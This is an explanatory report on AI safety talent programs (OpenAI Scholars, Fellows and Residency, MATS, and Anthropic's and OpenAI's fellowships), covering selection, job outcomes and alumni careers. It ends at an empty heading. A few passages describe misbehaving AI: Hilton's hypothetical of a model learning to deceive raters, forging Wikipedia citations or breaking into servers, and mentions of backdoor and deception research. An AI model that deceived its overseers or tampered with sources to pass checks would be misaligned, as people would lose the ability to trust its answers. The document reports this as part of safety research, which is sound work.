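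Alethea Power was a site reliability engineer, responsible for keeping large computer systems running. Power had wanted to work on AI for years but assumed it required a degree in the subject. At a Girl Geek X dinner in 2019, an OpenAI recruiter told Power that no such degree was needed and described the Scholars program. Power joined about three weeks before the pandemic began, and studied how GPT-2 represents grammar, with Payne as mentor. Power applied for a full-time job and received three offers from within OpenAI.

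Power chose a team trying to teach neural networks mathematics and reasoning. Power's first research paper came out a year later. It was on grokking, in which a network learns a general rule long after it has memorized its training examples. The program aimed to make the field more diverse, and in Power's case it seems to have worked. Power had the ability and the interest, but did not know that the job was open to people without an AI degree.

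Kim, by contrast, had a computer science degree, had done some machine learning at a startup, and lived with OpenAI researchers who had just published GPT-2. Kim credits the program with the move to OpenAI, but might well have found another way in.

Eloundou, the fourth, was on OpenAI's policy research staff by September 2022. Before that, she and Kim had worked on WebGPT, a model that searches the web to answer questions and learns from human feedback. TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, lists both among the WebGPT paper's 18 authors, with Hilton, Cobbe and John Schulman. Of the four hires' first projects, WebGPT was the closest to safety research.

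## The programs that replaced them, 2022–2026

After four classes of Scholars, OpenAI merged the Scholars and Fellows programs into a single OpenAI Residency, whose first class began in April 2022. OpenAI paid residents full salaries for six months, and they worked on its teams' active projects, with less emphasis on a curriculum. The Residency had one track for software engineers and a second for people who had done well in another field, such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and wanted to move into AI research.

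### From self-study to a team's project

Christina Kim was a Scholar in the last class and later mentored a resident. In her 2024 talk for OpenAI, she called the Residency "a much better program". Residents usually worked on a project with other members of a team, and she thought the Scholars' isolation was one reason OpenAI had replaced their program. Residents who got a job could also continue the same project. OpenAI at first admitted residents in classes, but by 2024 it took them whenever a team had room, so they lost the benefit of starting with a group.

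Brydon Eastman, an applied mathematician who had modeled the spread of breast cancer, was in one of those early classes. Eastman recalled that each resident had a manager, who decided whether to make a job offer, and a mentor, who did not. Residents could therefore ask the mentor basic questions, or ask how close they were to getting hired, without worrying about the impression they made.

The change probably made it harder for residents to choose safety work. Pamela Mishkin and Danielle Ensign had worked on safety as Scholars because they could pick their own topics, whereas a resident's team had often chosen the project before the resident arrived. Jacqueline Hehir, who managed the Residency, told an OpenAI information session that she tried to match residents with what excited them, and gave safety as an example. But the team had to have room for a resident, and candidates could learn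 little about its confidential work before joining. A resident on a safety team would be much closer to the lab's own safety work than most Scholars had been, but one on another team might do no safety work at all.

In this talk, given in August 2024, Hehir wrongly said that the Scholars program had been for people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees. It was for people from underrepresented groups, and OpenAI had told them they did not need a doctorate. Most Scholars started with much less research training than she suggested. Hehir had joined the company after the last Scholars finished, which may explain the mistake.

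### Testing the "one in six" claim

When it announced the Residency, OpenAI said that its mentorship programs had led to more than 20 full-time hires over the previous three years, "representing one in six members of our technical staff". This implies a technical staff of about 125 people, if everyone hired was still there. OpenAI did not say how many people had taken part, so the share of participants who got jobs can't be calculated from these figures.

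Public records show 12 Fellows in two classes and 32 Scholars who finished in four. Christine Payne was almost certainly in both groups, so she should count once:

12 + 32 − 1 = 43 people

OpenAI appears to have hired about half of the 43 people who went through the two programs, since "more than 20" means at least 21, or about 49%.

That percentage could easily be wrong. OpenAI made the claim around the end of 2021, so the three years it refers to may not include people hired in 2018. OpenAI may also have run more classes of Fellows than the two whose results it published. The table shows how the percentage would change in each case, assuming 21 hires throughout.

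| Who counts as a participant | People | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| All known Fellows and Scholars | 43 | 49% |
| The same, without the two classes that finished in 2018 | 30 | 70% |
| All 43, plus two more classes of six Fellows | 55 | 38% |

The second row excludes the first six Fellows and the first eight Scholars, except Payne, who is included as a member of the fall class.

There were probably other Fellows. In the same announcement, OpenAI described Jonathan Ward, from the last class of Scholars, as a former Scholar and Fellow. Ward was probably in a later class of Fellows than the first two, because Ward was not in the first, and everyone in the second had joined OpenAI full-time in 2019, whereas Ward was due to return as a full-time researcher in 2022.

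OpenAI did not name the people it had counted, so a list put together from public records is bound to be incomplete. At least seven of the 32 Scholars who finished got jobs at OpenAI: Payne, Alethea Power, Kim, Tyna Eloundou, Ward, Mishkin and Kata Slama. Mishkin and Slama co-wrote the 2022 InstructGPT paper, on training language models with human feedback. Others in OpenAI's count may have been Scholars who never mentioned it publicly, Fellows from later classes, or interns, if OpenAI counted internships as mentorship programs. Calculating a proper conversion rate would require a list of classes and hires, which OpenAI does not seem to have published.

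The claim is believable for a small company that recruited heavily from its own programs. But OpenAI counted hires for any technical job, so the claim is not evidence about safety hiring. Ward took a safety job on the Alignment team, while Kim had joined the Applied AI team as a software engineer.

### Getting into the Residency, and staying on

The Residency had no formal education requirements. One member of Eastman's class had dropped out of McGill University but had a strong portfolio of projects, and OpenAI had hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. The program was still hard to get into. Hehir said the technical bar was as high as for permanent staff, though the interviews tested mathematics and programming more than advanced machine learning. The staff interviews would have favored people who already worked in AI.

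Students could not work on their degrees during the Residency, and academics had to take leave. Hehir expected to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024, several times as many as in any class of Fellows or Scholars. Another former resident in her session recommended Spinning Up, the Fellows' old course.

OpenAI has published no conversion rate for the Residency. Hehir said the rate was very high, though not 100%, and that every resident who received an offer had accepted. Nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, according to *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025), but this is not very informative without knowing how many perform well.

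A more specific figure comes from Eastman's memory of a single class, Eastman's own, in which about half got full-time offers. Eastman also called conversion "quite high" later in the same conversation. Later classes may have done better, or half may have seemed high to someone who had been through it.

Eastman thought the residents who missed out were often too slow to produce results. Some, including several from academic backgrounds, had tried to perfect an idea mathematically before they had any evidence that it worked. Research training in another field had helped Fellows such as Sam McCandlish, but Eastman's account suggests that academic habits could also be a hindrance.

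Hehir said in 2024 that any resident could get a permanent job and that residents did not compete with one another for places. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) said only that "some" residents might be considered for full-time roles, depending on their performance and the company's needs, so a resident could do well and still have to leave. It offered $18,300 a month, or about $110,000 over six months, plus equity, compared with $60,000 for the last class of Scholars.

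### MATS and its narrowing entrance

By then, people who wanted to be sure of doing safety research had other options. One is MATS, an independent nonprofit program that started in late 2021, a few months after the last Scholars finished. Its fellows spend about three months in Berkeley or London working with a mentor from a lab, nonprofit or government institute. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80% are accepted, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

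MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook, including technical researchers without machine-learning experience. But its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, a rate of 5.5%.

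An unsigned MATS analysis of that round explains how applicants were ranked. A language model first removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. On the empirical track, for people who run machine-learning experiments, language models then graded the remaining applications, and each applicant received a score:

Score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*R* is research skill, *T* is technical ability and *S* is soft skills. Machine-learning engineering makes up half of *T*, and software engineering and mathematics make up the rest. MATS also multiplied *R* by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was from an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

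Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research skill, one in a directly relevant field and the other in a distant one. The second applicant's 80 becomes 48, which lowers their total by 16 points. To make up for this through technical ability alone, they would need to score about 46 points higher on *T*. Newcomers could still get in, but MATS gave a substantial advantage to people who had already done similar research. This was a reasonable way to find people who could be productive within 12 weeks, but it also means that many successful alumni were probably well prepared before they arrived.

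### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, who had been on OpenAI's early safety team, began its own program as a pilot in March 2025. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work with its researchers for six months without becoming employees. It wanted each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper. Such a paper would give a newcomer the kind of evidence that labs had asked of research scientists since 2017.

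The Anthropic Fellows Program grew quickly. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026, and the fellowship had been shortened to four months. Fellows choose a project proposed by a mentor, and the two shape it together. Fellows have less freedom than Scholars had, but their supervisor already wants the work done. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the program, including a study of how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data.

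(Anthropic also has a newer program called a residency, but this is for established technical leaders, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*.)

OpenAI followed with its Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI opened it to people from fields including computer science, social science and cybersecurity, and prioritized research ability over credentials (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley. OpenAI expects them to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It gives them credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems.

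OpenAI's residents are employees on its research teams and might not work on safety. Its Safety Fellows are certain to work on safety, but they do so from outside the company. They can test models that OpenAI makes available, but could not easily study how it trains them or examine one before release.

OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety-related teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). One was the superalignment team that Jan Leike had co-led, which OpenAI closed in May 2024. The Next Web described the fellowship as directing outside researchers to safety questions "at arm's length" instead of rebuilding the internal teams. OpenAI has not promised fellows jobs, and newcomers may not find a suitable team to join afterwards.

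OpenAI's announcement also left out the pay and the number of places. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. Anthropic's terms are nearly the same, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. MATS pays less but covers housing, meals and travel.

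| Program | Places | Length | Pay | Access to a lab's internal systems | Latest published job outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency | About 30 a year in 2024 | 6 months | $18,300 a month plus equity | Works inside a research team as an employee | "Very high" conversion, with no figure | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not announced | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | None | None yet; the first class is still at work | OpenAI, Particle.news |
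| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 people since early 2025 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Unclear; fellows in the pilot were not employees | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety | Anthropic, Anthropic, Built In |
| MATS | About 120 in summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month for winter 2027 | Unclear; MATS is independent of the labs | 75% of alumni work in alignment, transparency and security | MATS, MATS, MATS |

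### What the job figures count

The organizations that run the programs reported all the job outcomes in the table. Anthropic's figure is the more useful one to compare with OpenAI's "one in six", because it is a share of participants and includes only people hired for safety work. If it applied to all 200 fellows, at least 70 would have joined the company, more than all the known Fellows and Scholars combined. The real number may be lower, since the percentage covers past classes and the 200 may include people who have not finished. Anthropic also said it had helped many others get safety jobs elsewhere, but gave no number.

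Built In reported that between 25% and 50% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, though some fellows may have declined their offers. The range suggests that some classes did much better than others.

MATS uses a broader measure, which includes people working for any employer. Its 75% is slightly lower than the roughly 80% in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, when the program had had 446 fellows instead of 631. The drop may mean that many of the newest alumni were still looking for work, and MATS also described the field differently for each figure. It does not explain with either figure how it tracked its alumni.

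The employment figures from MATS's 2025 alumni survey are uncertain. The survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warned in an unsigned analysis that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organizations, with 50–80% or more in its summary but between 83% and 100% for each class in its table.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. Several programs gave different figures in different places.

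Even with complete replies, someone would have to decide which jobs count as safety work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that three alumni classed their own work as AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another, also at Anthropic, described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third worked on startups meant to improve safety, which many people would have counted as safety work.

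## Where participants were working by late 2026

MATS surveys its alumni, but Google, OpenAI and DeepMind seem to have published nothing similar about participants in their earlier programs. Finding out what became of those participants means looking them up one at a time through personal web pages, staff lists and papers. Enough time has passed to try, since even the last class of Scholars reached the five-year mark in October 2025.

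The table below sorts people into four groups. "Lasting safety researchers" were doing or leading safety work five years after entering a route. "Safety work for a time" covers people who did safety work after their program but left no clear public evidence from the five-year mark, so some may be lasting safety researchers. "Other AI research" covers people whose latest known job was AI work with a different aim, including policy research. Everyone else is "unknown." Appearing on a long author list isn't enough to place someone in another group, because it doesn't show what the person did or for how long.

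| Route | Admitted | Traced | Lasting safety researcher | Safety work for a time | Other AI research | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google residency | At least 160 or so | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | At least 157 or so |
| OpenAI Fellows | 12 in the two known classes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| OpenAI Scholars | 32 who finished | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 26 |
| Safety internships | 3 confirmed; the true number is unknown | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

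A zero here means only that nobody is confirmed to be doing safety research. Many of the people counted as unknown, whose later work is untraced, may be doing it now. Even if the four Scholars in other AI research all stayed there, the number of lasting safety researchers among the 32 could be anything from zero to 28. The traced people are also not a representative sample, because people with public careers are much easier to find.

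Google never published a total for its residency, so the figure of 160 is a rough minimum. The first two classes together had 62 members, and the second finished in mid-2018. The program had nearly 100 residents in November 2019, who must have been from later classes. Any class that started in 2020 would add to the total.

### Interns

Adam Gleave is the clearest example, on any of the four routes, of a participant who stayed in safety research. He began his first DeepMind internship in May 2019, co-founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in January 2022, and was still running it in May 2024. David Krueger had interned at DeepMind by 2018, and in 2023 he was leading a research group at the University of Cambridge that worked on AI safety. Siddharth Reddy's later work has not been traced.

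Two out of three is a much higher share than any of the programs had, but the comparison is unfair because Krueger, Reddy and Gleave were listed for doing and publishing safety research at DeepMind, while residents and Scholars were listed whatever they worked on. A fair comparison with the residency would include only residents who were already writing safety papers and count how many continued.

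Evan Hubinger may be a fourth. He did alignment research at OpenAI in 2019 with guidance from Paul Christiano, apparently as an intern, and in September 2026 Fortune (2026) identified him as the alignment science lead at Anthropic. He wrote that month that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He would be the only OpenAI intern in the table, but it leaves him out because the evidence for his internship is weaker than for the other three.

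### Residents

Justin Gilmer did safety work for a time. His 2018 paper on the rules of adversarial-example research came out about a year after his residency ended. There is no clear evidence of what he was working on at his five-year mark in June 2021. He was still a researcher at Google when Quanta Magazine wrote about him in 2023, but the article was about his progress on an old mathematical problem about sets.

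Azalia Mirhoseini, another early resident, became known for using reinforcement learning to lay out computer chips. She worked at Anthropic for a while and later co-founded a company that uses AI to design chips. Anthropic employs people to build models as well as to make them safe, so her time there does not by itself show a move into safety. Her career as a whole fits best under "other AI research".

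Linda Petrini, the third resident in the table, is now a freelance AI safety researcher and writer. Her case is also awkward, but the problem is with dates.

The first jobs of several other residents are on record, but a first job is poor evidence of what someone was doing five years after entry. Gilmer, for instance, turned to adversarial examples within two years of joining.

### Fellows

Christine McLeavey, formerly Payne, is the only member of the two known Fellows classes whom the table lists as traced. OpenAI described her as a 2018 Scholar and Fellow, and since she was not in the summer class of Fellows, it is safe to infer that she was in the fall one. By the time OpenAI announced its Residency, she was managing its Multimodal team, which worked on models that handle images and sound as well as text. The table includes her in both the Fellows' and Scholars' rows. Jonathan Ward was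 also a Scholar and a Fellow, but probably in a later class of Fellows, so the table lists Ward only among the Scholars.

Sam McCandlish left OpenAI in 2021 to help found Anthropic with Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, his two co-authors on a paper about the best batch size for training. Anthropic's founders wanted to make AI safe, but the company also trains some of the world's most capable models, and McCandlish specialized in efficient training as a Fellow. His move is consistent with either kind of work, so he remains among the participants whose type of work is unknown.

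Adding Jacob Hilton would be enough to change the Fellows' row. His background fits the fall 2018 class, but his membership is unconfirmed. He left OpenAI in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he has done safety research since. His MATS profile lists him as ARC's executive director, but that appears to be out of date, since ARC now lists Paul Christiano in that post and Hilton as one of five full-time researchers.

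Hilton's recent papers are clearly safety research. The dblp bibliography lists a 2024 paper, written with Christiano and two others, on defending models against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A 2025 paper with Gabriel Wu is about estimating the probability of very rare outputs. Ordinary testing will almost never catch a disastrous output that appears once in a trillion uses, so it would help to estimate the risk before one appears. Hilton also co-wrote the Anthropic Fellows Program study of how one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. He was at ARC before September 2023, the five-year mark for the class he may have belonged to, and was still publishing with Christiano a year later. If he was a Fellow, he is one who stayed in safety research.

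Mark Chen may have been a Fellow too. He joined OpenAI in 2018, led a team that adapted language-model methods to images, and was the company's chief research officer by 2025, according to Innovators Under 35's *Mark Chen* (2025). If he and Hilton were both in the fall class, the Fellows' row would show three people traced out of 12, one who stayed in safety research and two who went into other AI research. These numbers are so small that one old staff list could change the results.

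Another probable member of that class is Mikhail P., who entered OpenAI's fellowship in October 2018, according to The Org, a website that publishes company staff profiles. He had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had already worked as a machine-learning researcher at a company he co-founded, so he too was unusually well prepared for a beginner. His later work is unclear. OpenAI named the six members of the summer class, but their later work is also unclear, apart from McCandlish's move to Anthropic and Karl Cobbe's part in a 2021 paper.

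### Scholars

Jonathan Ward had the clearest safety job of any former Scholar. OpenAI announced that Ward would return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on its Alignment team. Nothing shows where Ward was working by the five-year mark in October 2025, almost a year and a half after OpenAI closed its superalignment team.

Pamela Mishkin also did safety work for a time. Mishkin's project on triggers for hateful text had a stated safety aim, and Mishkin then worked on InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The evidence stops before February 2025, when Mishkin's five-year period ended.

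Christina Kim began as a software engineer on OpenAI's Applied AI team. By May 2024 she had moved to post-training research, according to OpenAI. Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after it has learned to predict text, including training it on human feedback. Kim had by then contributed to WebGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. She said she came to the field because she had grown interested in artificial general intelligence and thought it might be the coolest technology anyone could contribute to. This is not a safety aim, so the table lists her under other AI research.

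Alethea Power is in the same group because of work on mathematics, reasoning and grokking. Tyna Eloundou is also in it, though her place is less certain. Her website lists her as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, a title that could cover nearly any research or engineering job there, and the site's newest post is from July 2021. By September 2022 she was on the policy research staff. McLeavey is the fourth member of the group.

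The participants whose work in late 2026 is unknown include some with obvious links to safety. OpenAI described Kata Slama's 2020 Scholars project as a network to predict epileptic seizures, and two years later Slama co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Kamal Ndousse studied how novice agents in simple grid worlds could learn by watching expert ones, and later joined Anthropic. Danielle Ensign had the most explicit safety motive of anyone in the last class. The table has no later job for any of the three, but that alone is not enough reason to count them as lost to the field.

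### Two papers, 33 authors

Several former Fellows and Scholars worked on WebGPT or InstructGPT, two OpenAI projects that trained language models on human feedback. The projects' author lists provide one of the few ways to count former participants.

WebGPT, from 2021, is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers a question. John Schulman, one of its authors, explained the method to TalkRL. The model first issues commands to search, scroll, click links and quote useful passages. When it has enough material, it issues a command to stop browsing and writes an answer that cites those passages.

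The model first learned to copy people who showed it how to do the task. The rest of its training was reward modeling, the method behind the backflipping robot and Krueger's agenda, with people comparing pairs of answers instead of video clips. A standard way to train the reward model is to give each answer a score, *r*, and assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers score the same, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer scores one point higher, the formula predicts people will choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

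Instead of training the model further on these scores, researchers can have it write many answers to the same question and keep the one the reward model scores highest.

Schulman said that the quality of the human data often mattered more than details of the algorithm. Random disagreement among the judges did not worry him much, since a large, noisy set of comparisons can be as useful as a small, clean one. He considered consistent bias worse because the model learns it. People tend to prefer longer answers, for instance, so a model trained on their choices becomes long-winded unless they are instructed to reward brevity.

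The team started with trivia questions, quickly got good results, and moved on to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

InstructGPT, from 2022, used much the same method for a broader purpose. GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than do what a user asks, so it might respond to a request for an explanation with more requests. The InstructGPT team trained it on demonstrations and comparisons for the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

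TalkRL gives both author lists, and matching them against the known members of each class produces these counts:

| Paper | Authors | Confirmed Fellows and Scholars | Share | Share if Hilton was a Fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18 | Cobbe, Eloundou, Kim | 17% | 22% |
| InstructGPT | 20 | Mishkin, Slama | 10% | 15% |
| Both, counting each person once | 33 | All five | 15% | 18% |

The Krueger who worked on WebGPT is Gretchen Krueger, not David. Five people, including Hilton and Schulman, worked on both papers, so 33 people worked on at least one (18 + 20 − 5).

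Five is a minimum, because some of the other authors may have been in classes of Fellows whose names are not public. OpenAI said at about this time that one in six of its technical staff had come through its mentorship programs, so 33 people picked at random from that staff would include five or six former participants on average. The author lists therefore give no sign that Fellows and Scholars were more drawn to this work than their colleagues were, or that the programs steered people away from it. However, the sample is too small to detect anything but a large difference, and some authors may not have been technical staff.

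Authorship is weak evidence of a safety career for other reasons too. A paper records a single project, which may have taken someone a few months. An author list of 18 or 20 people can include the person who had the idea, the person who built the browser, and the person who wrote the long guide for the people judging answers. WebGPT was on both Kim's and Hilton's publication records in 2021, but Kim later worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, while Hilton went to a small nonprofit to do theoretical research.

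### Safety research that became a product

The purpose of this work is also disputed, sometimes by the people who did it. When the science writer Chris Patrick interviewed Hilton about WebGPT for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, he described the project as safety research throughout. Hilton argued that if the people judging a model's answers can't tell whether an answer is true, they will reward whatever sounds convincing, and training will gradually teach the model to convince. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but he feared that a system much smarter than its users might learn to deceive them to keep getting good ratings. Citations help because a person with no knowledge of the subject can check the source.

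Hilton acknowledged the limits of checking citations. He imagined a future model that could give a false answer, edit a Wikipedia article to match and then cite it. If somebody stopped it from editing pages, it might break into Wikipedia's servers instead. Checking citations is a safeguard only as long as the model cannot tamper with the sources. Hilton thought that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice", meaning that researchers who align today's models learn skills they will need for more powerful ones.

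Schulman's account has a different emphasis. He also cared about truthfulness, and told TalkRL that GPT-3's factual errors were one reason for the project. But he had turned to human feedback because GPT-3 had impressed him and he thought the next frontier was making language models useful. He also saw WebGPT as a test of whether a language model could use tools to carry out a task with many steps. In that sense, it was progress toward more capable agents. OpenAI had tried something similar years earlier, with programs that controlled a web browser by looking at the pixels on the screen, but had given up because it was much too early.

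Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a version of WebGPT that people could talk to, according to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*. He handed it over to Schulman when he left for ARC, and it eventually became ChatGPT, which launched that November and soon passed a million users. One of the project's leaders had valued it mainly as practice for alignment.

Jan Leike also treats the two as compatible. On his web page, he lists InstructGPT among the publications of a career spent on "the hard problem of alignment", and mentions that he helped develop both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. He has a good case under the definition of safety work used here, at least for InstructGPT, because a system that follows its user's instructions does what people intend.

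But the same definition would also include a lot of ordinary product development. Customers want a chatbot that does what they ask, so a company would train one on human feedback even if nobody there had ever thought about catastrophe. Safety work can turn out badly, so whether this research counts as safety work is a separate question from its effects. Somebody who believes that ChatGPT set off a dangerous race between AI companies might argue that the research did more harm than good.

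The most workable approach is to classify people by their stated aims and leave those who stated none unclassified. Hilton explained in detail why he thought WebGPT would help with safety, and later did safety research not tied to a product. Kim gave a different reason for being in the field. This puts two people who worked on the same model in different groups, which is uncomfortable but probably right, since the question is about careers, not models. Cobbe and Slama have left no comparable statement, so they are unclassified.

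This approach favors people who talk about their motives. An engineer who spent five years training models to refuse dangerous requests but never gave an interview would also be unknown.

### Policy research

Policy work raises a similar problem. Before joining the Scholars program, Mishkin had spent several years between the public and private sectors, looking at how new technology could improve services. In a first post from the program, Mishkin expressed interest in how models make decisions and in how OpenAI framed "safety". A person with those interests could do safety work without training models, for instance by studying how a company decides that a system is safe enough to release.

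Whether a policy job counts as safety work depends on its subject. Research on preventing people from misusing a model, or on testing it for dangerous abilities, aims to avoid serious harm. Research on wages or copyright usually does not, though it may be valuable. Mishkin and Eloundou co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) with two others, estimating how many American workers' tasks language models could affect. Safety work in the sense used here is about making sure that models work as intended, whereas the paper was about what happens to the economy if they do. One could stretch the definition to include the paper, since mass unemployment would be a serious harm.

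Mishkin counts as having done safety work for a time, but Eloundou does not, because Mishkin's triggers project aimed to make a model's behavior safer. The projects linked to Eloundou are an imitation-learning system that she presented as a way to steer a model, a share of WebGPT, and the study of jobs. The distinction is slight. If Eloundou's policy work at OpenAI included research on misuse, she would belong in the same group as Mishkin, but we can't tell from a job title whether it did.

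### Coming to safety late

Petrini's career shows a weakness in the five-year test. Few former residents work as directly on safety as she does. After the Brain residency she was a research associate. She later worked at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, where she evaluated models for misalignment and the ability to copy themselves. She has since worked under contract for Anthropic, and her subjects include models that deceive their developers, sabotage their work, or pretend to share their goals.

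The date of her residency is not public. The test applies to her work in 2023 if she started in 2018, and to her work in 2025 if she was in the last class. She could therefore count as a lasting safety researcher under one start date but not the other. The table lists her under "safety work for a time", a cautious choice that may well understate her commitment.

The test can also mislead because it covers only the five-year mark. It would count someone who joined a safety project a month before that mark and left a month after it as a lasting safety researcher, but not someone who did three years of safety research, built products for three years and then returned for good. People do move between safety and product work, because the skills are much the same and the work often happens in the same buildings. Counting everyone who was doing safety work in late 2026, whatever they did in between,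 would add Petrini, and Hubinger if his internship were confirmed. But it would be unfair to the later classes, since a resident from 2016 has had ten years to move into safety research and a Scholar from the last class has had six.

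## Whether the programs made safety researchers or only selected them

A program can have successful alumni without having done much for them. OpenAI chose the eight Scholars in its second class from 550 applicants. Suppose that 2% of those applicants, or 11 people, would have become AI researchers anyway. If OpenAI was good at recognizing them, it could have filled all eight places from that group, and every Scholar would have become a researcher even if the program had no effect.

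A pure selection effect would be a difference in outcomes caused by who got in, not by what the program did for them. Selection probably mattered a lot, since only about one applicant in a hundred became a Scholar and many participants had prepared at length. Christine McLeavey had studied for a year before she applied for anything. Nadja Rhodes wrote in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* that she had already taken online courses in machine learning and deep learning, and that it helped not to start from zero.

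Some participants had also settled on safety before they joined a program. Adam Gleave was almost two years into a doctorate with Stuart Russell when he first interned at DeepMind, so his interest in the subject probably did not come from the internship.

### What participants credited

Participants tended to say the programs helped them. Rhodes listed as benefits a mentor, cloud computing, time and money to learn, and the visibility that came with OpenAI's name. Alethea Power told Girl Geek X that McLeavey, Power's mentor, was kind and supportive through the start of the pandemic and helped Power learn a great deal and finish a good project. Tyna Eloundou said the welcoming culture was one reason she stayed at OpenAI.

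These accounts are believable, but the people who gave them can only guess what they would have done without the programs. Things also went well for most of them. Power, McLeavey and Eloundou all worked at OpenAI and were speaking at an evening event that it used to recruit for its Residency.

Power's story also shows that a program can change someone's career before the program begins. Without a Scholars program for OpenAI's recruiter to recommend, Power might never have applied for a job there, whatever the quality of the mentoring. So even a program that only found able people could add researchers to the field, if those people would not have entered it on their own.

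### Two engineers who skipped the programs

In their 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson described how they both became engineers at OpenAI without going through a program.

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose its users' data. He became interested in AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, he had no research plan that he thought would make much difference to safety, and a genetic test had wrongly suggested that he had a heart condition.

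After a few months of small projects, he decided to look for an engineering job and asked Dario Amodei what he should learn. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 deep reinforcement learning papers that Josh Achiam of the safety team had compiled, and told him to read them and implement some.

Ziegler spent six weeks on this with a housemate, sometimes working 12 hours a day. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), they read 20 to 30 of the papers, usually reading for an hour and a half and then discussing for half an hour. They also rebuilt several well-known algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each one on an easy problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, before moving on to Atari games. They spent a week finding one bug, which was that a TensorFlow function failed to pass back part of the signal the network needed to learn.

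OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, both offered Ziegler a job. He joined OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer. He thought that without him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least the next six months.

Ziegler's preparation was a lot like the first two months of an OpenAI fellowship. Achiam was developing his reading list into Spinning Up, the course that came out of the Fellows' curriculum. Ziegler had a housemate to study with and advice from the head of the team he wanted to join. He mainly lacked a salary, and he said he was privileged to be able to take the time off.

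Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University after three years because she found the work solitary and slow. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and asked whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project for her afternoons and evenings. She moved to San Francisco before she had an offer, and then got the job. She later joined Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, where she learned much of the TensorFlow she needed on the job.

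Unlike Ziegler, Olsson had not set out to work on safety. Some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI and she was curious why, but she also mentioned prestige and pay. At OpenAI, she realized how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, which encouraged her to steer her career that way. Much of her interest seems to have come from working there.

The guide that Olsson wrote for 80,000 Hours recommends much the same preparation as Ziegler's:

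- Pick a subfield that matters to the lab you want to join, and read a few dozen of its main papers.
- Rebuild a few of the algorithms those papers rely on. Original research is unnecessary at this stage, and so is a focus on safety.
- Send your plan to the team early, so that its manager can tell you what to leave out.

Six weeks of full-time work is about 240 hours, a little more than the guide's minimum of 200. Olsson mentioned residencies and fellowships only near the end, among the options for people who could not get a safety job right away.

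### Where Ziegler and Olsson went next

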